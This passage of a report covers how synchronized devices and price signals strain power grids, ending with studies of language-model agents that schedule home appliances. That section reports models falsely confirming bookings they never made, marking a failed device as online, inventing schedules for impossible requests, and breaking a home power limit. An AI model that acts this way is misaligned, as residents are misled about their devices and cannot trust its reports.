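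Shi and colleagues then simulated recovery from a city-wide blackout in 2035, with electric cars in 30% of homes, heat pumps in 40% and much more solar power. If the operator reconnected 30% of the city's normal load within 15 minutes in the evening, the surge exceeded the available generating capacity in 5.7% of cases. Surges were larger on average at night (0.81 to 0.85 GW) than in the evening (0.61 to 0.67 GW), but there was more spare capacity at night.

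Random delays for car chargers, short reductions in heating settings and faster reconnection of solar panels together lowered the evening risk to 1.9%. Shi and colleagues do not show how much each measure contributed. Reconnecting fewer customers at a time was more effective. When no more than 15% of the load was reconnected in the first 15 minutes, the surge never exceeded the available capacity, even without the other measures. However, this prolongs the blackout for customers still waiting, and their homes continue to cool.

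### What staggering and gradual changes cost

After an air-conditioning event, a utility can also release homes in groups. In the example with 1,000 air conditioners, releasing all of them at 19:00 produces a load of 3 MW. If the utility instead releases 250 homes an hour, and the others draw their usual average of 1.5 kW each, the load peaks at about 2.25 MW, when one group has almost recovered and the next has just started. But the last group has to wait until 22:00, three hours longer, in homes 2°C warmer than the residents want. Releasing a group every half-hour halves the wait, but the load still peaks at about 2.6 MW because each recovery lasts longer than the gap between groups.

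Sacramento staggered the start of its events for another reason, which was to keep the reduction in demand constant. Under the rules for reserve capacity, thermostats count only for the reduction they deliver in the weakest of four hours. In the four-hour events of 2024, staggering raised the reduction in the weakest hour from 0.34 to 0.48 kW per home. The average over the event fell from 0.70 to 0.54 kW because many homes took part for only some of the hours. Staggered starts do not prevent a recovery surge if all the homes return to their old settings at the same time.

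Liddell and colleagues suggest raising the setting gradually over several hours instead of in one step. Reversing the change gradually after an event would also spread out the recovery. A gradual increase reduces demand more slowly at the start, which makes it less useful in an emergency. Residents might find gradual changes more comfortable, although the evidence for that is modest. *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, a dissertation on 1,400 single-occupant homes, found that occupants responded to a change of 4.4°C after a median of 15 minutes and to a change of 1.1°C after a median of 30 minutes.

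How the thermostat receives the change also matters. In spring 2025, Bourg and colleagues sent thermostats a new command every hour to adjust their settings to follow the price. Residents received up to seven notifications per event, and no thermostat completed all its commands on any test day. Sending the whole gradual change in a single command might avoid this, but they did not test that.

Pre-cooling, which utilities often use to keep homes comfortable, increased the average reduction from 0.60 to 0.77 kW in the summer 2025 tests. But slightly more residents opted out on days with pre-cooling, and some told interviewers that they noticed the temperature more when a warm period followed a cool one. With only 63 homes, the difference in opt-outs may be due to chance.

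Central control can also do no better than leaving thermostats alone. *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (2026) reports a field test with heat pumps and electric water heaters. On winter days, the new control system lowered peaks by an average of 2 to 5 kW compared with ripple control, an older method that switches groups of devices with signals sent over the power lines. It did not lower peaks compared with no control. No participant reported unwanted temperature changes, so discomfort does not explain this result. Heat pumps that cycle independently already run at different times, and on a cold day few of them can stop for long.

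Better information about the network may allow larger cuts in peak demand. *Optimal Coordination of Heat Pump Demand Flexibility and Battery Energy Storage* (Aschidamini, Castiglio and Resener, 2026) simulated a network in which half the homes had heat pumps and half took part in central control. Scheduling their pre-heating and temperature reductions together with the network's voltage equipment cut the peak by 23.1%.

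Random timing has another drawback when thermostats are meant to respond to grid frequency in an emergency. Units that react to the same frequency can synchronize and make it oscillate. Random response times prevent this, but Kasis and Lestas (2020), in *Frequency Regulation with Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, point out that the units may then respond too late. They propose fixed frequency thresholds instead and derive conditions under which the units do not synchronize.

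### How heating differs from car charging

*Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a German simulation of electric cars and heat pumps on a rural network with 99 customers and a 250 kVA transformer. Software scheduled each device separately to minimize its cost, using past market prices that did not respond to the devices' demand. In a winter week with cars at 30% of the connections, the transformer's load peaked at 143% of its rating. Adding heat pumps at 30% of the connections raised the peak to 253%. When the cars instead started charging at random times and the heat pumps followed the demand for heat, adding the heat pumps raised the peak by only about ten percentage points.

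The size of the heat pumps explains most of this. At −3°C, each simulated home needs 2.7 kW of heat, which a heat pump can supply with about 0.8 kW of electricity. But each simulated unit can draw 8 kW, so 30 of them running together draw 240 kW, nearly the transformer's whole rating. They refill their heat stores in about 20 minutes, and the software schedules them all for the cheapest quarter-hours. Hein and colleagues chose this large size as a stress test. Thirty units of 3 kW would add at most 90 kW, though each would need about an hour to refill its store. Varying the heat pumps' power, efficiency and storage from home to home lowered the peak by only 1% to 3%, because every home still had the same price.

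At −3°C, a full heat store lasts two to three hours. A car that arrives at 17:00 and leaves at 07:30 can wait much longer. The simulated cars need about 61 kWh a week. British drivers typically charge two or three times a week, so each charge takes roughly three to four hours at 7 kW, and three or four cars can charge one after another in a night. Heat pumps can take turns within an hour or two, but they cannot delay a cold evening's heating until after midnight.

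The difference is greatest after an outage, when the homes are already cold. Shi and colleagues estimate that with electric cars in 30% of Indianapolis homes, charging adds about half the area's normal demand after a five- or six-hour outage that ends in the evening. Heat pumps in the same share of homes add more than twice the normal demand in very cold weather. Charging can be delayed several more hours without the driver noticing, so delaying the cars first leaves more capacity for heating.

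## Frequency disturbances caused by many small devices acting alike

Every home on a connected grid shares the same frequency, so devices that react to it can act together across a continent, whereas a surge after an outage affects one city. German engineers identified this danger in the country's solar units around 2011.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current, and disconnects the panels if grid conditions go outside set limits. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by FNN, which writes technical rules for German networks, traces the problem to a rule that required generators on the low-voltage network to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. When the panels on a single roof disconnected, this was harmless and even slightly helpful, because a high frequency means that the grid has too much power.

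Solar capacity then grew until about 9 GW could have shut down at once in strong sunshine, as much as 9 to 13 large power stations produce, according to the German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services*. The reserve for sudden imbalances on continental Europe's shared grid could counter at most 3 GW.

Suppose a fault leaves that grid with 3 GW too much power on a sunny day. The frequency climbs to 50.2 Hz, and solar units producing 9 GW disconnect. The surplus becomes a shortage of 6 GW, twice what the reserve can cover. If the grid has ten times Britain's minimum stored energy, the frequency begins to fall at about 0.13 Hz per second and, with nothing to slow it, could pass 49.5 Hz within six seconds. At 49.5 Hz, wind turbines, biomass plants and other small generators with an installed capacity of 27 GW would also have disconnected. BMWi says the operators could no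 longer have stabilized the grid in that case.

This chain of events never happened. It required a large fault during strong sunshine, so the solar units posed no risk at night. Even during the day, panels across a whole country rarely all produce their full rated power at the same time.

Each inverter measured the frequency at its own connection and compared it with the same threshold. The inverters did not communicate, and no price or command coordinated them, but the frequency served as a shared signal, much as the start of a cheap tariff period does for car chargers. Varied thresholds would have made the same equipment far less dangerous. Had the thresholds for the 9 GW been spread evenly between 50.2 and 51.2 Hz, a rise to 50.3 Hz would have disconnected only 0.9 GW, which would have helped reduce the surplus.

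A network operator can watch a night-time charging peak grow from year to year. The identical thresholds, however, had no visible effect while the frequency stayed below 50.2 Hz, so operators could not tell from normal operation how much capacity depended on them.

### Replacing 315,000 settings

Since April 2011, new solar units have followed a different rule, under which their output falls gradually as the frequency rises. FNN proposed the same gradual reduction for about 4 GW of older units and varied shutdown thresholds for the rest. The programme covered about 315,000 units of more than 10 kW that started operating after 1 September 2005. Smaller systems, including most of those on single-family homes, were exempt. NS Energy reports that these minimum requirements were meant to keep the programme cost-effective, and that Denmark and Italy might need similar measures.

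FNN forecast that the solar retrofit would cost 65 to 175 million euros, or roughly 200 to 560 euros per unit, excluding the network operators' administrative costs. A technician usually had to visit the site, because remote adjustment was often possible only for units much larger than 100 kW.

An ordinance that took effect in July 2012, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), required network operators to carry out the retrofits and plant owners to cooperate. According to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014), the work took longer than planned because it involved so many owners, installers and manufacturers. The government later extended the ordinance to about 21,000 plants with the 49.5 Hz setting.

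A company could correct a bad setting in home energy agents much faster by sending an update over the internet. But a single update could also give millions of devices the same bad setting overnight, whereas the German solar units took years to accumulate.

### Steps at the turn of the hour

The continental grid's frequency also deviates at predictable times every day. Demand changes smoothly, but generators sell much of their output in blocks of constant power, so many power stations change output together when a new block begins.

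Suppose morning demand rises steadily by 4 GW an hour, and generators sell hourly blocks equal to the average demand in each hour. Just before 08:00, they produce 2 GW too little. At 08:00, they step up by 4 GW and produce 2 GW too much, so the frequency rises. In the evening, when demand is falling, they step down at the start of each hour and the frequency dips. With quarter-hour blocks, each step is 1 GW and the mismatch never exceeds 0.5 GW. Real power stations need several minutes to change their output, and reserves correct part of the mismatch.

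On 1 October 2025, the European day-ahead market switched from hourly to quarter-hourly blocks. In *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations*, Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) compared the grid frequency in the following three months with the same months of 2024. They used a limit of 0.075 Hz, the largest regular deviation that Europe's system operators consider acceptable.

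| October to December | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total time at least 0.075 Hz above 50 Hz | 2.23 hours | 0.61 hours |
| Total time at least 0.075 Hz below 50 Hz | 3.49 hours | 1.70 hours |
| Clock hours with a deviation of more than 0.075 Hz | 458 | 288 |
| Clock hours with a deviation of more than 0.1 Hz | 62 | 39 |

Large deviations vary a lot from year to year, so the reform may not explain the whole improvement. But between July and September 2025, just before the switch, they lasted almost eight hours in total, which was comparatively high, so the grid was not already becoming more stable.

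The change also strengthened the quarter-hourly pattern in grid frequency. Prices now often follow a saw-tooth within each hour, which gives owners of batteries and chargers an incentive to switch them every 15 minutes. Each switch may involve less power than an hourly one would, but switching can happen four times as often.

One large dip, at 22:00, remained after the reform. Böttcher and colleagues think it probably occurs because wind turbines slow down or stop to comply with night-time noise limits, which in Germany apply from 22:00 to 06:00. If so, a rule with a fixed starting time causes a regular frequency deviation without any price signal, and changing the market does little to remove it.

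Price-responsive homes could either reduce or increase these deviations. If retailers correctly predict that 1 GW of charging will start at midnight, they buy a block of electricity that starts at midnight too. The chargers reach full power within seconds, but if the power stations ramp up evenly from five minutes before midnight to five minutes after, they produce 0.5 GW too much just before midnight and 0.5 GW too little just after. If the retailers did not predict any of the charging, the shortage is the full 1 GW.

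ENTSO-E (2019), the association of European system operators, named large loads that start or stop on the hour, along with generators, as a cause of such frequency deviations. It asked companies whether they would be willing to spread their switching over a longer period.

### When a regular deviation meets a fault

A regular frequency deviation uses up reserve that the grid might need for something else. In January 2019, the power measurement on four lines between Germany and Austria froze, so Germany's automatic control used false data. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) reports that this fault lowered the frequency by an average of 0.03 Hz over a long period. The usual deviation at the change of the hour during the evening peak added to this drop.

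Together, the frozen measurement and the evening deviation pulled the frequency almost 0.2 Hz below normal on 10 January. About 1.5 GW of demand was disconnected, according to Böttcher and colleagues, but the grid stayed in operation. Neither disturbance was unusually large. A new regular step in demand from home energy agents would add to the risk in the same way, even if the grid could easily absorb it on an ordinary evening.

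### Battery self-tests at the start of the minute

A much smaller pattern recurs exactly once a minute in nine grids from Iceland to Australia. In most of them, the frequency drops at the start of each minute, which implies that demand rises slightly at that moment. *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale* (Hartmann, De Din and colleagues, 2025) traces the pattern mainly to uninterruptible power supplies, batteries that keep computers and other sensitive equipment running during an outage.

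In measurements of power use across a research campus in Jülich, Germany, the one-minute pattern appeared only at transformers that served backup batteries. In one building, the manufacturer confirmed that the battery tested itself every minute. Buildings with a computing centre but no backup battery did not show the pattern. On Mallorca, whose grid has its own frequency, the pattern was absent in late 2019 but present in 2025, after companies had installed large batteries in the Balearic Islands.

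The evidence does not rule out other devices. A smart baking oven on the campus also drew power in regular peaks and set its clock over the internet. Ordinary household equipment with accurate clocks could therefore contribute to the pattern, although none of these devices responds to prices.

In the Nordic grid, the deviation regularly exceeded 0.01 Hz, enough to activate reserves. It also grew in Britain, but when Hartmann and colleagues used NESO's inertia data to convert the frequency pattern into power, they found no significant increase in power. The same small swing in demand had a larger effect on frequency because the grid had less inertia.

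A small swing in demand may be enough to disturb the frequency. Their formula, which leaves out damping and resonance, implies that on a grid with 120 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, demand that swings 5 MW above and below its average every minute moves the frequency by 0.01 Hz in each direction. About 700 car chargers draw 5 MW. In a real grid, the swing would usually have to be larger, because reserves and frequency-sensitive demand counteract it.

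A simple remedy is to have each battery start its tests at a different point in the minute, which would cancel out most of the peaks. Two of the Jülich buildings had batteries that ran their tests just after the start of every minute, while a battery from another manufacturer shifted its starting point each day. Staggering the tests has no downside for backup batteries, because it doesn't matter when in the minute they run. Owners of home batteries that earn money by reacting before others do would be harder to persuade to accept a delay.

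### Dutch batteries that follow the imbalance price

The best-documented recent case of price-responsive equipment disturbing a grid's balance is in the Netherlands. Electricity traders there settle the difference between their planned and actual supply or demand at an imbalance price, calculated for each quarter-hour. They can earn money by deliberately deviating from their plans in the direction that helps the grid, which is called passive balancing. To enable this, TenneT, the Dutch system operator, publishes the grid's balance every minute, with a short delay.

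This works well as long as the response is moderate. Suppose the grid is 300 MW short, and the owners of 800 MW of batteries see the high price. If all the batteries discharge within seconds, the shortage becomes a surplus of 500 MW. The next signal shows a low price, so the batteries switch to charging at 800 MW, and the grid is 1,100 MW short. TenneT's own reserves respond too slowly to offset these swings.

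In March 2025, the country's network operators and TenneT described such swings to the Dutch regulator in Netbeheer Nederland's *Codewijzigingsvoorstel beperking regelsnelheid passief meeregelen*. On one morning, the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 GW between 08:00 and 10:00, while four large sites rapidly switched on and off. The simultaneous timing made the weather an unlikely explanation. The average variation within a quarter-hour rose from about 40 MW in late 2023 to about 60 MW in the summer of 2024. Foreign system operators had complained about the effect on the European frequency.

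The document does not give that effect in hertz, but a rough estimate is possible. Continental Europe's 3 GW of fast reserve reaches full power when the frequency is 0.2 Hz from normal. If nothing else responded, an imbalance of 1 GW would move the frequency by about 0.07 Hz, just under the 0.075 Hz limit for regular deviations. The true figure is probably lower, because some demand changes with frequency. The Dutch swings have not caused a blackout, although Netbeheer Nederland warned that in extreme cases they could lead to an emergency.

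How much home batteries contribute is unclear. The four measured sites were large, and two trade associations pointed out that nobody knew exactly which companies were causing the swings. But home batteries take part in passive balancing. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes passive balancing as the business model of aggregators such as Zonneplan and links its sudden, simultaneous use to the oscillations. The network operators also say, in Netbeheer Nederland's *Spelregels nodig voor netbewust gebruik van thuisbatterijen bij huishoudens en MKB* (2024), that home batteries trading on energy markets put extra pressure on the grid.

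### Slower signals and slower batteries

From 3 December 2024, TenneT first tried publishing the signal with a five-minute delay to discourage traders from responding to it. By February 2025 the swings had decreased somewhat, though not enough. But traders who still respond to a delayed signal are reacting to an older situation. One trade association asked whether publishing the balance in real time would let companies stop before they overshot. TenneT agreed that it would, but feared that some companies would then create an imbalance on purpose to profit from it.

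The network operators also proposed that equipment responding to the signal change its power by no more than 20% of its capacity per minute. In the example, the 800 MW of batteries would then add only 160 MW in the first minute. TenneT could adjust its reserves at the same pace, and owners who saw the shortage shrinking could stop adding power. But with a five-minute delay, even a battery that stayed within the limit would reach full power before the signal showed its effect. TenneT intended the longer delay to be temporary.

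The trade associations objected that the limit would be hard to enforce and that its effect might not last, since a fivefold increase in installed battery capacity would let the fleet change its output as fast as before. Enforcement was the decisive problem, because a battery may change its output for many reasons and the regulator could not see how the operators would check which changes were responses to the published signal. The operators withdrew the proposal in January 2026 and promised a broader one later that year, according to Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026).

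Meanwhile, the balance was changing direction more often. *aFRR pays better than passive imbalance*, an article by Wampack, which sells control equipment for batteries and solar parks, cites TenneT figures showing that the share of quarter-hours in which the grid needed correction in both directions rose from 17% in 2024 to 27% in 2025. TenneT attributes this partly to fast equipment following the same price and partly to closer links with other countries' balancing markets, so the increase cannot be attributed to batteries alone.

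TenneT does not want to end passive balancing, because it would then have to buy much more balancing energy itself. For the same reason, Sweden is considering publishing its own balance closer to real time. In *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026) find that the practice can bring in cheap equipment that cannot take part in the formal balancing market, but risks overcorrection. They add that companies respond to imbalance prices even where this is forbidden, so a ban alone does not prevent the problem.

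Equipment that doesn't respond to prices can also disturb the grid's frequency. According to SMARD, the German regulator's electricity market site, small solar units feed in power regardless of demand, which can endanger frequency stability as their number grows. Charging batteries at midday helps, provided they don't all start and stop at the same time.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut power to nearly 60 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal, some of them for around 17 hours. It happened on a sunny day with low electricity prices, so it might look like generators or batteries reacted to prices in unison.

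The official investigation instead traced the Iberian blackout to a rapid rise in voltage, which made more generators disconnect. ENTSO-E (2026), summarizing the final report by a panel of 49 experts, attributes the rise to oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in how operators regulated voltage, rapid reductions in output and the disconnection of generators in Spain. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, stresses that neither a lack of inertia nor too much renewable energy caused the collapse.

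The rapid reductions in output are the only item on the list that might involve prices, and ENTSO-E's summary does not attribute them to prices. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which covers the panel's earlier factual report, says that growing renewable output that morning lowered day-ahead prices and increased Spain's exports to as much as 5 GW. It adds that solar and wind output followed its usual pattern and was similar to that of the preceding days. The American research institute EPRI found that voltage in Spain was unusually sensitive to changes in output and exports, and that few large generators able to control voltage were running.

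Prices may therefore have influenced power flows, as they do every day, but the blackout is not evidence that price-responsive homes can bring down a grid. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports that, according to manufacturers' data, many small solar inverters disconnected because of high voltage. As in the 50.2 Hz problem, protection settings were a reason many small units stopped within a short time, although voltage, unlike frequency, differs from street to street.

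### How large a swing a grid can absorb

If about 430,000 car chargers of 7 kW all started within seconds of each other, the added demand would equal continental Europe's 3 GW reserve. With the 11 kW chargers in Hirth's German simulation, about 270,000 would be enough, less than 3% of the 9.5 million price-responsive cars he assumed.

Exceeding these figures means exceeding the planned protection, but it does not necessarily cause a blackout. A step somewhat larger than the reserve pushes the frequency further from normal, but some demand falls with the frequency, and batteries and power stations outside the reserve may respond. If that is not enough, automatically disconnecting some customers can still keep the rest of the grid running, as it did in Britain in August 2019. The continental European grid has also withstood repeated swings of 1 to 1.5 GW in the Netherlands, which took several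 minutes to build up and reverse.

Comparing a swing with the reserve can also understate the risk. A swing that stays within the reserve on a normal day may exceed what is left of it when a power station has just failed or the frequency is already low at the turn of the hour. It may also push the frequency past a threshold at which other equipment reacts. Before the German retrofit, a surplus of about 3 GW could have caused a loss of generation three times as large.

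Spreading chargers across Europe reduces the risk less than one might expect. A car in Poland and a car in Spain draw on the same reserve, most of the continent keeps the same clock time, and linked wholesale markets often make the same hours cheap in several countries. Differences in tariffs, plug-in times and software still cause cars to start charging at different times. Hundreds of thousands of chargers would have to switch within seconds to exceed the continental grid's reserve, whereas the Dutch swings concerned system operators abroad with only a few large sites and some fast batteries involved.

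## Language-model agents that schedule one home's appliances

If language-model agents find the cheapest hours as reliably as mathematical optimizers do, a street full of them will put the same load on its transformer as a street full of optimizers would. Two studies measured how close the agents come to an optimizer's results. El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl tested an agent with Austrian wholesale prices in *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025), and Jonah and colleagues tested one with the British Octopus Agile tariff. Each agent schedules a washing machine, a dishwasher and a 7.4 kW car charger for a single home.

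### From a request to a booked slot

Both agents use a method called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The language model works out what to do next, calls a software tool, reads the result and repeats this until it has finished. If a resident asks it to charge the car as cheaply as possible, the steps are roughly these:

1. The agent fetches the next day's prices, which come in 96 quarter-hours in Austria and 48 half-hours in Britain.
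2. It looks for a deadline. The Austrian agent reads the resident's online calendar, where an event called "Working Hours - in Office" at 08:00 implies that the car must be ready by then.
3. A tool adds up the prices in every window long enough for the job. A six-hour charge takes 24 quarter-hours, so there are 73 possible windows in a day.
4. The model picks a window, normally the cheapest one that meets the deadline, and calls another tool to book it.
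5. The agent tells the resident the start time and the expected cost.

The British agent can also fetch a weather forecast and estimate the output of the home's solar panels before it searches.

The language model therefore does little of the arithmetic. It selects which tools to call, in what order and with what limits. In the Austrian design, a coordinating agent assigns each appliance to a specialist agent with its own instructions, while the British design uses one agent. Neither study switched a real appliance on or off. The Austrian agent saves its schedule to a file, and Jonah and colleagues used archived prices and simulated requests.

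### How close the agents come to the lowest bill

El Makroum and colleagues carried out 75 runs on one day in October 2025, using three openly available models. Each model found the cheapest window for the washing machine in all five attempts. When asked to schedule all three appliances, Llama-3.3-70B succeeded every time. Qwen-3-32B scheduled all three only once, and that time it missed the cheapest window for the car. GPT-OSS-120B never scheduled all three and usually stopped after the washing machine.

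In the other 45 runs, the models had to say which three hours of the day were the most expensive. Without special instructions, no model used the tool that could calculate this, and every answer was wrong. When the instructions named the tool and explained how to read its result, every answer was right.

Some of the scheduling failures probably came from how the model passed on its commands. In the Austrian system, software extracted those commands from the model's free text. Jonah and colleagues compared this with function calling, in which the model returns the name of a tool and its inputs in a fixed format. They tested five models on 12 tariff days between April and June 2026, three times each. The table shows the results for function calling. The last column comes from separate tests in which the cheapest schedule broke a rule or something else went wrong.

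| Model | Scheduled all three appliances | Found the exact lowest cost | Handled conflicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 100% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 97% | 36% | 50% |

Every model became less reliable with free-text commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only half of its runs. In most of its single-appliance failures, it called no tool but still confirmed the schedule, so the resident would have believed the appliance was booked.

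Most errors in function calling cost almost nothing. For every model, the median schedule cost at most 0.01% more than the optimum. The costly mistakes came mainly on days with volatile and negative prices, and the worst, by Qwen-3, more than doubled the bill.

The three commercial models then scheduled seven consecutive days, one evening at a time. Over the week, the household would have paid £51.27 with a timer set to midnight and £24.10 with the best possible schedule. The agents' schedules cost between £24.63 and £25.00, so they captured 96.7% to 98.0% of the available savings. A simple rule that started each appliance in the cheapest half-hour did worse than the timer, at £55.33, because long jobs can run on into expensive half-hours. One week in a single simulated home is weak evidence about annual savings, but in this test the agents chose schedules that were nearly the same as an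 optimizer's or cost nearly the same.

### Cheap schedules that break a rule

GPT-4o-mini found the cheapest possible schedule in every ordinary run, but when the home had a 9 kW limit, it exceeded the limit every time. The charger alone draws 7.4 kW, so under this limit it cannot run alongside either of the other two appliances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within the limit every time by running the three appliances one after another.

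In two of the tests, the requested charge could not finish before the deadline, and the correct response was to report this. In 12 attempts each, Qwen-3 invented a schedule seven times and Llama-3.3 six times, while Claude and Gemini never did.

In another test, the car had just enough time to charge before a 06:30 deadline. Claude's and Gemini's outputs both included the correct deadline, but they scheduled the charge half an hour too late to meet it, and Qwen-3 scheduled it about ten hours too late. At 7.4 kW, losing half an hour would leave the car 3.7 kWh short, about 8% of the charge, which many drivers would not notice.

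When the instructions put hard limits ahead of cost, Qwen-3 no longer made its mistake, but the half-hour error remained. The change also made some results worse. Llama-3.3 correctly reported half of the impossible requests before the change and none after it.

### An independent check before a device acts

An agent can give a correct explanation and still make a wrong booking, so Jonah and colleagues recommend that a conventional program check every schedule before any device acts on it. The program would verify that each appliance runs for long enough, finishes by its deadline and stays within the home's power limit, and that no booking is missing or duplicated. It would reject an invalid schedule or pass it to an optimizer for repair. They have not yet tested this arrangement.

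*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares two ways to use a language model to schedule the charging of several cars at one site under a shared power limit. A model that wrote the schedule directly broke hard limits, while one that passed the problem to an optimizer and explained the answer did not. This supports having conventional software calculate the schedule.

The proposed check protects one home from its own agent. It would not detect herding, because the schedules of 100 neighbours can all be valid and still overload their shared transformer. Repairing faulty schedules with an optimizer might make the homes' schedules more alike. To prevent an overload, the program would need a limit that accounts for the neighbours' load.

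### Agents that manage a home through a power cut

In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) gave agents control of simulated devices and more than 90 tools connected to Home Assistant, free software that runs in millions of homes. They tested nine models in a total of 810 runs, with four hours' warning of a power cut, one hour's warning or none. After the power returned, the agent had to restore devices that were off, had the wrong settings or had failed to reconnect.

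With the original instructions, the best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, fixed 96% of the faults, while GPT-5-nano fixed only 20%. Half of the runs used instructions that an optimization program had rewritten. These runs generally left more charge in the car's battery, which also powered the home during the outage, but supplied less power to critical equipment. Qwen3.8-27B supplied 84% of critical demand with the original instructions and 62% with the rewritten ones.

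Some of the mistakes would be hard for a resident to spot. When a television plug failed to reconnect, GPT-5-mini sent a message that marked the plug as online, then treated that status as proof that it worked. GPT-OSS-20B switched off a fridge that the system had labelled as critical. Other agents described the problem correctly but did nothing. GPT-5-nano responded to a disaster warning by starting to write a software bug report.

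A warning of a power cut also reaches many homes at once. In one run with advance warning, the car charged from 28% to 49% at its default rate, but could have reached 69% if the agent had raised the charging limit and rate. Preparing well would have almost doubled the energy the car took from the grid. The study scored agents on how much charge they added, which is sensible for one home. But if a whole district received the same wildfire warning, agents that scored well could overload its transformers before the power cut began.

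The instructions for restoring the home could cause a similar problem. Under them, the agent had to restore critical devices first, and the researchers counted car chargers, heating and water heaters as critical, largely because they use a lot of power. If many homes on a street did this, they could add to the surge that follows an outage. The study did not measure either effect because every run involved only one home.

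### From one home to a street

None of these studies simulated several homes together. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez created 39 simulated homes, but used 38 of them only to develop and check the rewritten instructions. In *Evolving LLM-Derived Control Policies for Residential EV Charging and Vehicle-to-Grid Energy Optimization* (2026), a language model writes and improves the program that controls one household's car charger. The following estimate for a street is therefore an inference.

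On the day El Makroum and colleagues used, the cheapest six hours for charging ran from 00:15 to 06:15. Suppose 100 neighbouring homes have the same 7.4 kW charger, the same prices and the same request, and every agent chooses this window. Their cars then draw 740 kW from 00:15, compared with 185 kW at a coincidence factor of 0.25. The cheapest schedule also runs the washing machine and dishwasher between 02:45 and 04:15, which brings each home to 11.2 kW and all 100 homes to 1,120 kW, not counting their other demand. In the British simulations, a transformer for 205 homes was rated at no more than 500 kVA.

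On a real street, not every home has a car, and not every car charges each night. If 29% to 43% of the 100 cars charge, as in the British meter data, they draw about 215 to 318 kW.

That share could rise if agents also chose which night to charge the car. When Jonah and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a whole week of prices, it spread washing and dishwashing across the days at close to the lowest cost, but the request specified which days to charge the car. An agent that could choose those days might wait for the cheapest night of the week, and its neighbours' agents might do the same. For now, Agile customers learn their prices only a day ahead, so an agent would have to rely on forecasts to compare nights across the week.

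The closest evidence for a whole street comes from conventional optimizers. In a German simulation by Hein and colleagues, where each device minimized its own cost, cars at 90% of the connections pushed the transformer to 478% of its rating. Central scheduling designed to minimize the peak removed every overload caused by demand. When the researchers added a network charge that varied by time of day, the week's highest load occurred during reduced-charge hours in 99 of 104 weeks, compared with 53 without the charge. The peak was still at least 89.8% as high as it was without the charge.

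A language-model agent would probably react to the same prices much as an optimizer does. The commercial models matched the optimizer's cost exactly in 86% to 100% of ordinary runs. Simulations with optimizers are therefore a reasonable guide to what many such agents would do, except on days when several schedules cost the same.

### Whether errors and different requests spread the load

Agents in different homes can make the same mistake, so their errors may not scatter charging times across a street. Both scheduling studies set the models to a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the most probable continuation of its text. Homes with the same model, prices and request will then usually get the same schedule, even if it is wrong. Different models can also share a mistake, as models from two companies did with the half-hour deadline error.

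Small timing errors also do little to reduce the load on a transformer, since two six-hour charges that start half an hour apart still overlap almost completely. An agent that schedules no charging reduces the night load, but it may leave the driver with an empty battery in the morning.

Different starting times help more with grid frequency, but both agents schedule in whole slots, so every start falls exactly on a quarter-hour or half-hour. Agents that choose different slots would still switch their chargers on in groups.

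All the models in these studies are weaker than the best ones available in December 2026. Stronger models would probably make fewer booking errors and follow the optimizer's schedule more closely, so they are likely to herd somewhat more, though no more than optimizers already do. They could also be better at following an instruction to avoid the busiest hours, if they had a way to know which hours those were.

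Differences between households' requests may not spread the load much either. If one resident wants the car ready by seven, another by eight and a third "before work", all three cars can charge from 00:15 to 06:15, so the cheapest schedule is the same. A driver who leaves at 05:30 would have to start a six-hour charge by 23:30. Shift workers who are away at night would spread the load further.

Cars also need different amounts of energy, so they charge for different lengths of time. In the Austrian schedule, the six-hour job starts at 00:15, the two-hour job at 02:30 and the 90-minute job at 02:45. Although the starts are spread over two and a half hours, all three appliances run together for an hour and a half. Cars could overlap in the same way around the cheapest hours, leaving the transformer with nearly the full combined load.

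Solar panels give some homes a reason to run appliances at other hours. Taking the forecast into account saved the British household about 14p a day in overcast weather. In Jonah and colleagues' example, the agent moved the washing machine and dishwasher into daylight hours but still charged the car overnight. On sunny days, when the price of grid electricity was often negative around midday, using more of the home's own solar power cost the household about 15p a day more.

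The midnight timer cost about twice as much as the agents, so the agents must have moved much of the load to other hours. A street with both timers and agents would therefore probably have a lower peak than one where every home used the same method.

Language models may affect the grid more by increasing the number of homes that respond to electricity prices than by changing what each home does. El Makroum and colleagues argue that complicated settings discourage people from using home energy software. They cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the number of such systems would have to grow from 4 million in 2020 to 32.7 million by 2030 to meet climate targets. If residents can ask for a lower bill, many who never programmed a timer may start to change when they use electricity.

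### What decides in products sold in 2026

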